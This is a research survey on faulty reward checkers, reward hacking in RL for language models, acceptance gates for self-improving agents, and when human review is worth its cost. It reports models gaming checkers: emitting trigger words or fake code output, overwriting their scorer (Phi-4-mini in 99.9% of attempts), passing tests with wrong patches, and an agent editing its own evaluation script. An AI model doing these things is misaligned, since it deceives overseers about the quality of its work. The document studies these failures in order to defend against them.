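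When answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86–93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35–58% of correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the source of these figures, also found that false rejections become more common as the model being trained gets stronger.

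Many of these rejections have little to do with mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four common checker configurations. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop could be enough to get a correct answer rejected. These errors are easy to fix once someone has found them.

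Xin also found a checker whose false acceptances followed a fixed rule. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer above that. Its overall false-acceptance rate on these off-by-one answers was 16%, an average that hides the pattern.

Test suites tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

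The tests for larger projects have the same weakness. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model try to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites the 28.5% success rate from the first version of the study. Rajan later found that three of the 14 patches counted as successes were actually correct fixes, which lowers the rate to 22.4%.

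That rate was for Claude Sonnet 4. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the same tasks, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Both rates count any patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix, and some of those patches may be legitimate alternatives. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Both attackers had also seen part of the developers' fix, which a model in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

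Wrong patches can also pass tests when nobody is attacking the tests. Rajan examined 873 of the solutions used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. A second model reviewer would have put the share higher, and no person labelled the cases.

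The tests in SWE-bench Verified can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions. A test suite can therefore be too loose about one part of a task and too strict about another.

### Tests that a model writes

Tests that a model writes to strengthen a weak test suite can reject correct code. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches, then ran each test on the developers' correct fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. The causes included a wrong import path and a test that required the opposite of the documented behavior. Adding such tests to the suite would make it reject correct patches instead of accepting wrong ones.

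A judge was little help in finding the good tests. Across four runs, it said that 92 tests blocked the wrong patch they were meant to block. Running the code could check 61 of these verdicts, and 31 were correct. In one run, the judge reported that seven of eight vulnerable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one. The first version of Rajan's paper relied on such verdicts when it reported nine of 11 tasks repaired, and Gupta and Joshi's survey repeats that result.

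When an agent writes its own tests for a new bug, no developers' fix exists yet, so it can run them only on its own patch. If the patch fails a test, either the patch or the test could be wrong. If the agent keeps only the tests that its patch passes, it will throw out good tests that expose a bad patch and keep bad tests that share the patch's mistake. Passing the remaining tests then shows only that the agent's patch and tests agree, which is a consensus signal even though the tests run real code.

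*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of program repair by language models, counts a model-written test as valid only if it fails on the original faulty program and passes on the developers' fix. An agent can run the first check by itself, which removes tests that never detected the bug. For the second, it needs outside evidence of what the program should do, such as examples from the person who reported the bug.

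The 61.9% figure comes from one older model and 11 tasks, and writing a test against a particular wrong patch may be harder than writing an ordinary test. But Rajan also cites a benchmark on which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected wrong ones. Models can do much better when a correct patch is available for comparison. A later version of Rajan's procedure, which ran every test on both the reference patch and the wrong patch, produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

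### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real checkers tend to fail on particular kinds of output. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on something in the question or the response, such as a format or a word. A model can learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic error, but it can't exploit a verdict that flips at random.

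Two models were trained to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that can be checked exactly, and one type of error was introduced at a time. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%. The table gives their accuracy after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
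| Refuses half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Refuses right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random checker errors did limited harm, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false rejections did even less harm, because the models learned to avoid the format that caused them. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

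Systematic false acceptances were much worse. When the checker accepted near misses, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, so training stalled. Training plateaued in a similar way when the checker rewarded a particular opening word. The models began their answers with that word and still did most of the sums correctly, but the reward gave little training signal for improving at them.

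The programming word led the models to write something that looked like code, followed by an invented result, without running anything. The checker rewarded these responses, and the models lost the ability to do the sums.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure called conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of responses that contain trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that response $y$ would have under a perfect checker. Then

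$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average, and rewarding them tends to cause a plateau. A negative value means they are worse than average. In that case, training tends to collapse if the trigger is already common, but a rare trigger usually disappears before the model can exploit it. Calculating the measure requires a perfect checker, so it explains these results better than it could predict new ones.

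Measuring $J$ would not have predicted the collapse. The checker with the programming word never rejected a correct answer, so its $J$ could not fall below zero, and the theory for random errors predicts collapse only when $J$ is negative. That theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but here the model could get wrong answers accepted on every question by adopting one habit. Wilson and colleagues also found, in their analysis of majority voting, that errors do the most damage when they push the weights in the same direction.

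A low initial error rate does not stop models from exploiting a checker either. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer. This reduced initial false acceptances but made the outcome worse, probably because the models learned to aim too high or too low. Making the error less dependable helped, and the models did not exploit the programming word when it worked only half the time.

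They also tried replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. For the errors that caused a plateau, one trusted step in ten restored most of the lost progress. For the programming word, as mentioned earlier, one trusted step in ten only delayed the collapse, while one in two prevented it. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. By then the faulty checker accepted everything, so nearly all the useful learning came from the trusted steps.

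### What happens with naturally faulty checkers

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors deliberately, and accidental errors may be harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi compared training on a programming benchmark's original, weaker tests with training on stronger ones. The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tasks by only 0.2. The share of wrong programs among those accepted did not grow over 800 steps. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks, so a good average can hide a few bad test suites.

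Models have exploited some naturally occurring weaknesses in checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker tested only the labels that a model gave to examples, although the task was to find the rule behind them. From about step 250 of training, the reward kept rising while true performance stalled. The damage was greater when a model could overwrite the program that scored it. In one such experiment, Phi-4-mini did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the tasks.

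Replacing a rule-based checker with a language model can make matters worse. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that model-based checkers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training. *TinyV* (2025) consults a small model only when the rule-based checker has rejected an answer. This recovers correct answers in unusual formats, and Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points. It can also accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected, and the study does not report how often that happens.

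There is little direct evidence about self-improving coding agents. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The trained models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. The survey found no study that trained agents on long tasks with imperfect checkers, so what is known about those checkers comes from audits like Rajan's. Egashira and colleagues found the split between delay, plateau and collapse in OLMo models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, so it does not seem to be specific to Qwen.

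A developer can't find false acceptances by studying the rewards alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing a case where every accepted response is right with one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both cases, so the training runs and their records are identical, and no monitor that relies only on those records can distinguish the two. The proof doesn't cover a monitor with its own evidence about correctness, such as a person who reads the responses.

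They then trained a very small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to a set of rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's responses passed the checker, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues repeated the training with audits that checked whether accepted responses were correct. Their method uses the errors found in the audits to adjust each update, making those errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The shortcut was the same in every prompt, so a modest sample was bound to reveal it.

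## How should a test decide whether a system keeps a change to itself?

A gate can use a good test and still let in many useless changes, because most edits an agent proposes to its own instructions or code don't help, scores vary by chance, and a long run may reuse the same test tasks hundreds of times. The gate's design has to allow for these problems as well as for faults in the test itself.

### A written acceptance condition

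Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, sets out an acceptance condition for an agent that modifies itself. A new version replaces the old one only if all of the following hold:

1. Its score on held-out tasks exceeds the old version's by at least a set amount, $\tau_p$.
2. Its safety score reaches a set minimum.
3. Its risk exceeds the old version's by no more than a set amount.
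4. Any new permissions it needs are among those already approved.
5. The record of where the change came from is complete, and the developer can restore the old version.

The agent can't alter the thresholds, the tests or the audit log, and the gate rejects a change if evidence is missing. If the coding agent proposed a tool that solved ten more held-out tasks but needed unapproved network access, the gate would reject it.

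The paper proposes a design and reports no implementation. Its condition for accepting a change includes a fixed criterion, a held-out test, rollback and an evaluator that the agent can't edit. But it doesn't specify how large $\tau_p$ must be to rule out chance, and it doesn't require the two versions to have equal budgets. An agent that makes five attempts at each bug will usually beat one that makes two, so a gate that ignores budgets may accept a change that only increases the number of attempts.

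### When few proposals are real improvements

Suppose the coding agent proposes 1,000 edits, of which 50 are real improvements. If the gate passes 90% of the improvements and 10% of the other edits, it accepts 45 improvements and 95 others. Only about a third of the accepted edits are then real improvements.

Passing every good edit would barely help, raising the share from 32% to 34%. Reducing false acceptances helps much more.

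| Share of bad edits that pass | Edits accepted | Real improvements among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 32% |
| 5% | 93 | 49% |
| 1% | 55 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 46 | 98% |

Low error rates require many test tasks. Suppose the old and new versions get different results on 20% of tasks. With 200 held-out tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points from chance alone. To pass only 10% of useless edits, the test must require a lead of about 4 points. An edit must then improve the true score by about 8 points to pass 90% of the time. Detecting a 2-point improvement with the same error rates would take about 3,300 tasks.

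A second test on new tasks raises the share of real improvements with less testing, because only the 140 edits that passed the first test need it. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent, about 41 good edits and 10 bad ones remain, so 81% of the accepted edits are real improvements. Repeating the test on the original tasks would help much less, since an edit that happened to suit those tasks would probably pass again.

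### How a held-out test wears out

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what a loop would accept if none of its proposals helped. The loop keeps any proposal that beats the best score so far. If the noise in the scores is independent, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being a new record, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. With 99 useless proposals, the expected number of acceptances is

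$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

The best score also rises by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the system appears to gain 5 points without improving. In a real loop, the versions usually attempt the same tasks, so their errors are correlated and the numbers will differ.

Reusing the tasks also lets the agent adapt to them. If it sees which held-out tasks it failed, it may write advice that fits only those tasks. Even a total score gives it some information it can use to adapt. Ordinary corrections for multiple tests don't cover this, since they assume that nobody used earlier results on the same tasks to design the next candidate.

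In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a gate called REUSE, whose only output to the agent is which candidate it accepted, if any. For every possible sequence of verdicts, one could work out in advance what the agent would propose next. With one candidate per round, ten rounds allow 1,024 sequences. The resulting list of possible proposals doesn't depend on the test tasks, so correcting for its length is enough.

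Suppose the run has reached round $t$ with $p$ acceptances so far and $K$ candidates per round. If $H$ is the number of possible histories that lead to this point, REUSE gives each comparison an error allowance of

$$\text{allowance} = \alpha \cdot \frac{w_t \cdot v_p}{H \cdot K}, \qquad H = K^p \cdot \binom{t-1}{p}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the maximum allowed probability of any false acceptance in the whole run. The weights $w_t$ and $v_p$ divide $\alpha$ among rounds and numbers of earlier acceptances. The gate uses only the tasks on which the two versions had different results. It calculates the probability that a version that was no better would win at least as many of these tasks as the candidate did. It accepts the candidate if this probability is below the resulting share of $\alpha$, minus a part reserved for estimating the size of the gain.

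This guarantee makes the gate less sensitive. Suppose $\alpha$ is 5%, each round has eight candidates, and two versions differ on a tenth of 2,000 tasks. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest improvement the gate can reliably detect is about 2.7 points in the first round. By round 100, after three acceptances, it is about 6.0 points with the same tasks.

Sun and colleagues compared several gates on one task, predicting the type of forest cover from tabular data. A small language model proposed changes to the prediction program for 200 rounds. Each gate used the same 2,000 test examples throughout a run, and 50,000 other examples showed whether an accepted change had really helped.

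| Rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate in the round, if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Significance test at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Same test, corrected for the number of comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

About 19% of the changes the simplest rule accepted were false improvements, yet its final gain matched that of REUSE. On this task, false acceptances made the record of progress unreliable without making the final system noticeably worse. They would matter more if a bad change could disable a safety check. An ordinary significance test removed most false acceptances, although it doesn't guarantee a limit on them over a whole run.

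The difference between the last two rows is harder to explain, because REUSE accepted more changes than the corrected test even though its formula requires stronger evidence once it has accepted a change, at the same 5% level and with eight candidates. Sun and colleagues also let the developer use separate development data to choose one candidate before applying the gate, which relaxes the formula. If they did so here, some of REUSE's advantage may come from the 20,000 development examples.

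Fresh test tasks in each round would remove the adaptation problem, but they cost more, and the gate would still have to account for the number of comparisons. Confidence bounds help with reporting. REUSE adds a cautious estimate of the gain from each accepted change to a running total, which gives a lower bound on overall improvement. Sun and colleagues cite studies of repeated benchmark use that found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts, so less strict gates may often be adequate.

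### Two systems judged by benchmarks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with scores on coding benchmarks. Their agent reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts ten tasks, and stronger versions attempt more.

The test for keeping a version is deliberately lenient. An archive keeps every version that compiles and can still edit code, and a higher score only makes a version more likely to be chosen as the parent of the next one. A weak version uses some computing time but doesn't replace a better one, and it may contain a feature that becomes useful later. The agent can't change the rules for keeping versions or choosing parents.

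Over 80 iterations, performance rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified. In a separate experiment, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The search also used these benchmarks as a guide, so the final scores include some luck. But choosing the best of 81 versions that each solve 20% of tasks would add about 7 points by luck on a 200-task benchmark, far less than the 30-point gain on SWE-bench Verified.

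Zhang and colleagues report that the features the agent discovered also help with other models, benchmarks and tasks. Sun and colleagues tested a similar way of choosing parents in their forest-cover experiment, and 34 of about 190 accepted changes brought no improvement. This gives some idea of how often such a search may record false progress, though the task was very different.

AIDE², the system in Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, has a stricter gate. One agent rewrites the code of another, which then works on problems in machine learning, algorithm design and agent engineering. Each version gets the same dollar budget per task. The agent being tested sees a public score as it works, but a private score on held-out data determines whether the rewrite replaces the current version. Any increase in the average private score is enough.

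In an eight-day run, AIDE²'s gate accepted 7 of 99 rewrites, and the average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The number accepted is weak evidence of progress, because noise alone would produce about 4.2 acceptances under the assumptions of Chen, Zhu and Zheng. The timing is somewhat stronger evidence, because acceptances due to noise become rarer as a run goes on. Only about 1.3 would be expected after step 25, but AIDE² had five.

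Four benchmarks that were not used in the selection provide better evidence. The table shows scores for the initial agent, the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85, and an agent that human engineers developed over two years. Higher scores are better.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (algorithms) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
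| Step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| Step 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Human-engineered | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

Both later versions beat the initial agent on all four. The two rewrites accepted after step 47 brought a clear further gain only on ALE-Bench, and the small differences on the other three are within the margin of error. The weather result comes from one task, with three runs per agent.

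Srikanth and colleagues also looked for false gains when agents wrote small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents optimised each program's speed in isolation, and the researchers then put the programs into real training code to see whether the gain survived. The rate of false gains fell from 55% for the initial agent to 32% for the final one, a useful reduction, though it rests on 38 cases.

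The final agent also contained at least one addition that did nothing. It had a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but the rule never changed which solution the agent chose. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single false acceptance can derail the rest of the search.

One change affected the evaluation. A scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the rewritten agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault and did not exploit it, but an agent that can repair its evaluation may also be able to distort it. Scores on that task from before and after the patch also aren't fully comparable, so a developer should make such repairs outside the loop and then rescore the old version.

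### When a gate fails

Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, accidentally ran their system without a working gate. The system detects AI-edited medical images among real brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The weights of its 8-billion-parameter model stay fixed. In each of 20 rounds, the model studies its errors on 40 labelled images, then writes notes and builds image-analysis tools.

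The gate compares the system with and without each proposed change. On the round's own images, the number of correct answers must not fall. On 100 separate images, it may fall by at most one. These checks remove harmful changes but don't require a change to help. A change that flipped ten of the 100 answers at random, each as likely to become right as wrong, would pass the second check about 62% of the time.

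In one batch of runs, a bug in the scoring code made every comparison a tie, so every change that reached the gate passed. One configuration finished at 69.5% accuracy, compared with 87.0% when the gate worked. Chen and Feng therefore credit testing before admission with 17.5 points, and any mechanism that improves reflection with at most 6.5. The 6.5-point mechanism compares a tool's readings with its past readings on real and fake images. Merging three separate reflections on the model's errors added 4.0 points.

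The 17.5-point figure probably overstates the gate's benefit. When Chen and Feng repeated the gated configuration with two new sequences of learning images, it reached only 76.5% and 74.5%. Its average over three runs was 79.3%, almost the same as the 79.5% that the detector scored without self-improvement. The only run without a gate scored 9.8 points below the gated average. Here the gate seems to have prevented damage, but the gated detector didn't improve on average.

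The configuration that merged three reflections did better, scoring 86.5% and 81.5% in two runs. On a separate set of 2,000 undistorted images, it scored 87.9%, and the original detector scored 76.5%. All the results come from one detector and one family of benchmarks, and the loop needs correctly labelled images in every round.

Adding safeguards didn't always help. Majority voting over repeated verdicts lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the main 200-image set but raised the average over four sets by 0.5. Both differences are well within the margin of error, so voting had no clear effect. Restoring an earlier version whenever accuracy dropped reduced the score by 4.5 points, possibly because it also discarded useful changes, but that effect is uncertain too.

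A limit on the number of notes did much more harm. A bad note in the first round led the detector to accept nearly every image as real, and the limit then blocked the notes that could have corrected this error. Final accuracy was 63.0%, and the detector caught only 26% of the fakes. Rolling back to a known good version could have undone the damage.

Another configuration accepted seven changes in one round after each had passed alone. Together, they raised the share of real images it recognised to 94% but cut the share of fakes it caught to 72%. The system then scored near zero on the validation images with or without each new change, so the gate could not reliably detect later damage. Chen and Feng responded by testing the whole batch and checking that the gate can reproduce answers already known to be correct. A developer could also occasionally submit a deliberately harmful change to confirm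 that the gate rejects it.

### Who should apply the test?

The detector with seven changes still had an overall accuracy of 83.0%, which hid how many fakes it missed. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, argue that an agent working to raise an average score is poorly placed to notice such damage, and conclude that something outside the agent must decide whether to accept a change. An outside program can also make an agent continue after it has declared itself finished, which an instruction at the start of a run can't do.

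One example is a model of how much land burns in different parts of the world. An agent searched for a better formula and produced two serious candidates.

| Candidate | Global score | Change in the boreal forest score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The difference in global score was too small to mean anything, but the aggressive formula made predictions much worse for forests that do burn. A separate judge examined the regional results and rejected the formula. In another run, the outside program made the agent continue after it had stopped, but the extra work left the original formula in place.

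The judge was GPT-5.5, the same model that ran the research agent. It had a separate role and could act after the agent finished. The regional scores it read were outside evidence, but its opinion was still a consensus signal. A fixed rule that no region may lose more than 0.02 would have led to the same choice between these two candidates without a judge.

Srinivasan and Paragiri instructed agents to check regional results, but the agents still damaged results in the boreal regions. That supports enforcing the criterion from outside. Srinivasan and Paragiri used a second copy of the model as the judge and didn't compare it with a fixed rule, a different model or a person, so their study doesn't show that a second copy is the best option. Their clearest evidence also comes from a single run.

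A fixed rule for each region needs an allowance for noise in that region. If ten regions each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the gate will reject about 40% of changes that harm none of them. Wider margins or more data would lower that rate. A judge may be more useful for deciding which unexpected patterns to investigate, while acceptance depends on measured results and fixed limits.

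### How many published systems meet these conditions?

In an audit completed in October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. Ninety of the studies describe their own system as recursive self-improvement, and the table shows how many of those 90 report each practice.

| Practice | Studies out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks not used for any selection | 54 |
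| Comparison at an equal budget | 33 |
| At least two complete runs with outside evaluation | 20 |
| Acceptance rule that allows for noise | 17 |
| Control with removed or randomised feedback, or changes that can't help | 17 |

The audit found 14 systems that change their own evaluator, scoring criteria or tests. For eight of them, the studies report no fixed outside reference for those changes. The audit treats a practice as absent if the study doesn't report it, even if the researchers carried it out. It did not count rollback or write access to the evaluator.

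The full count probably overstates how many studies used separate, unused tasks for testing. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174. In the corrected sample, 45% of the studies that describe their systems as recursive self-improvement used separate tasks, compared with 60% in the full count, and 14% repeated their runs, compared with 22%.

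Few studies test whether a system has become better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at editing its own code. This is plausible, but coding performance isn't a direct test of that. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend giving the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing what they produce. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, four report such a comparison.

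Srikanth and colleagues tried a similar test with AIDE². They used the version accepted at step 47 and the human-engineered agent separately to improve the same starting system, in three 50-step runs each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show that either was better at improving it.

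## What does outside checking cost, and when is human review worth it?

Every outside check takes computing time or someone's attention, and some checks also reject good changes. Machine checks usually use few resources. Human review uses far more per decision, so a developer needs a way to work out which decisions justify it.

### What machine checks cost

*TinyV*, which consults a small model only about rejected answers, lengthens each training step by 6%, according to Gupta and Joshi. They also describe a hybrid of rules and a model that raised scores by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. A run that takes 100 hours with rules alone would take about 106 hours with *TinyV* and 126 with the hybrid. Proof checking adds more time. The Lean pipeline described earlier at first tripled the length of a training step.

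A more accurate verifier doesn't always produce a much better model. xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than the rule-based checker Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A second verifier can help most where the rules reject many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct.

Good test suites take little effort to run once written, and a developer can limit the repair work by finding the worst suites first. In the study of leaky programming tests mentioned earlier, 16 sample solutions per task were enough to predict which suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the reward for wrong code. In another study, closing loopholes in the graders for agents' tasks cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing the agents' success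 rate.

Gupta and Joshi also put the cost of automatically repairing nine leaky test suites at $3.60. That figure is a poor guide to the real cost, because the count of nine depends on verdicts from the unreliable judge mentioned earlier. Where no correct patch exists yet, a person usually has to supply evidence of what the program should do, and that person's time costs more than the computing.

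The cost of rejecting a correct patch depends on what happens next. Suppose the coding agent submits 800 correct patches and its test suite rejects 10% of them. If the agent retries each rejected patch once for $2, the 80 false rejections cost $160. If an engineer investigates each one for $60, they cost $4,800. If the agent drops the patches and nobody investigates, the developer loses their value without knowing it.

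### When a review pays for itself

Let $p$ be the chance that a change is bad, $d$ the share of bad changes that the reviewer catches, $L$ the loss if a bad change passes, and $c$ the cost of the review. Sending the change to a person is worth it when

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

Suppose an edit to the coding agent's instructions has a 5% chance of being bad, an engineer catches 60% of bad edits, and each one the engineer misses costs $2,000. Reviewing an edit then saves $0.05 \times 0.6 \times 2{,}000 = \$60$ on average, which pays for half an hour of the engineer's time at $120 an hour.

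This version leaves out delay and false rejections. If waiting for the review costs $w$, the reviewer refuses a share $f$ of good changes, and a refused good change would have been worth $G$, the condition becomes

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c + w + (1-p) \cdot f \cdot G$$

Suppose the engineer needs only 20 minutes, so that $c$ is $40. The review saves more than that, but it also causes a delay that costs $10, and the engineer refuses 5% of good edits worth $300 each. The right-hand side is then $40 + 10 + 14.25$, or about $64, which slightly exceeds the savings.

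$p$ and $d$ have to describe the edits that reach the reviewer after the machine checks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits are bad, and a test suite catches 40 of them and passes all the good ones. The engineer then receives 960 edits, of which 10 are bad, so $p$ drops from 5% to about 1%. The value of a review falls from $60 to $12.50, even if the engineer still catches 60% of the remaining bad edits. She may well catch less, since defects that get past tests tend to be subtle. With these figures, a $60 review pays only when a bad edit would cost more than $9,600.

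With a good test suite, people have little reason to review ordinary changes and more reason to review changes the tests don't cover, such as edits to the tests themselves.

### Losses that cannot be undone

When a developer can roll a change back, $L$ is mostly the damage done before somebody notices. An edit that costs $100 a day and goes unnoticed for 20 days costs $2,000. Monitoring that spots the problem within four days cuts the loss to $400 and the value of the review to $12, so accepting the edit and monitoring it is cheaper than reviewing it first.

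Monitoring doesn't help in the same way when the whole loss happens at once. A company can't take back the weights of a model that strangers have downloaded, or restore customer data that has no backup. For a loss of $10 million, a one in 100,000 chance of a bad change justifies the same $60 review.

The expected-cost rule also treats a thousand small losses as equal to one enormous loss with the same total. This is reasonable for a company that can absorb either, but not if the enormous loss would destroy the company or fall on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose each change has a one in 10,000 chance of causing such a loss. Over 1,000 changes, the chance of at least one is 9.5%. A reviewer who catches 60% of the changes that would cause one lowers that to 3.9%, which may still be far too high.

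A second reviewer who also catches 60%, with independent errors, would bring it down to 1.6%. Two reviewers who share a blind spot would lower it less, as would two similar models. Making the loss reversible, by keeping a backup or releasing the change to a few users first, is often better than adding reviewers. If neither is possible and the remaining risk is still too high, the gate should block the change.

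### The queue

A reviewer also has limited hours. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, changes that arrive at random, and review times that vary at random around an average. If the reviewer can handle $\mu$ changes a day and $\lambda$ arrive, the average time from arrival to decision, in days, is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The table assumes a reviewer who can handle 100 changes a day. The last column shows how much one more change per day adds to the total waiting time for all changes. For small increases, this is $\mu/(\mu-\lambda)^2$.

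| Changes arriving per day | Average time per change, days | Total delay added by one more, days |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 95 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |

In an eight-hour day, 0.05 days is 24 minutes. If an agent speeds up from 90 changes a day to 99, the average time rises from 48 minutes to a full working day. Above 100 changes a day, the backlog grows without limit. At 110 a day, it grows by ten changes a day and reaches 300 after a month.

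The last column matters for the expected-cost rule because a change that joins a busy queue delays the ones behind it. If each day of delay costs $20 per change, sending one more change to review adds about $5 in delay costs at 80 arrivals and $80 at 95. The $60 review from the example is therefore worth sending on a quiet day but not on a busy one. A fixed routing threshold doesn't account for this difference, so the developer should raise the threshold as the queue fills.

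Agent-written changes may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If each round takes the same time, a reviewer who could handle 100 human-written changes a day can handle about 89 from agents. When 80 changes arrive a day, the average time to wait for and complete a review is roughly double what it would be for human-written changes. When 95 arrive a day, the backlog keeps growing.

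A person who spends just under five minutes reviewing each change needs a full working day to review one hundred. According to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), developers spend 10–15% of their time on code review, which at that pace is enough for 10 to 15 changes a day.

A reviewer can always clear a growing backlog by reading faster, but then $d$ falls, and the length of the queue doesn't show it. If she catches 30% of bad edits instead of 60%, each review in the example is worth only $30. It is safer to decide in advance what happens to changes nobody has time to read. Changes that are easy to roll back can go through with monitoring, while those that could do permanent damage should wait for review.

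### Decisions that tests can't settle

For some decisions, there is no test to run. Chen and colleagues distinguish verifying a result from the earlier problem of choosing what deserves evaluation, which a research agent faces whenever it picks its next experiment. Their ranking of signals doesn't address that choice.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, studied one part of that choice, whether a proposed experiment could answer its research question. They took 1,099 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR and reduced each to a hypothesis and an experimental plan, with the results removed. They labeled each plan using the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the full paper, and left out papers with middling scores. Twelve language models then judged the plans.

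With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 74.0% of the unsound proposals and recognised 91.8% of the sound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, the models passed only 19.9% of the unsound proposals but recognised only 36.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had been the best of the twelve, rejected everything.

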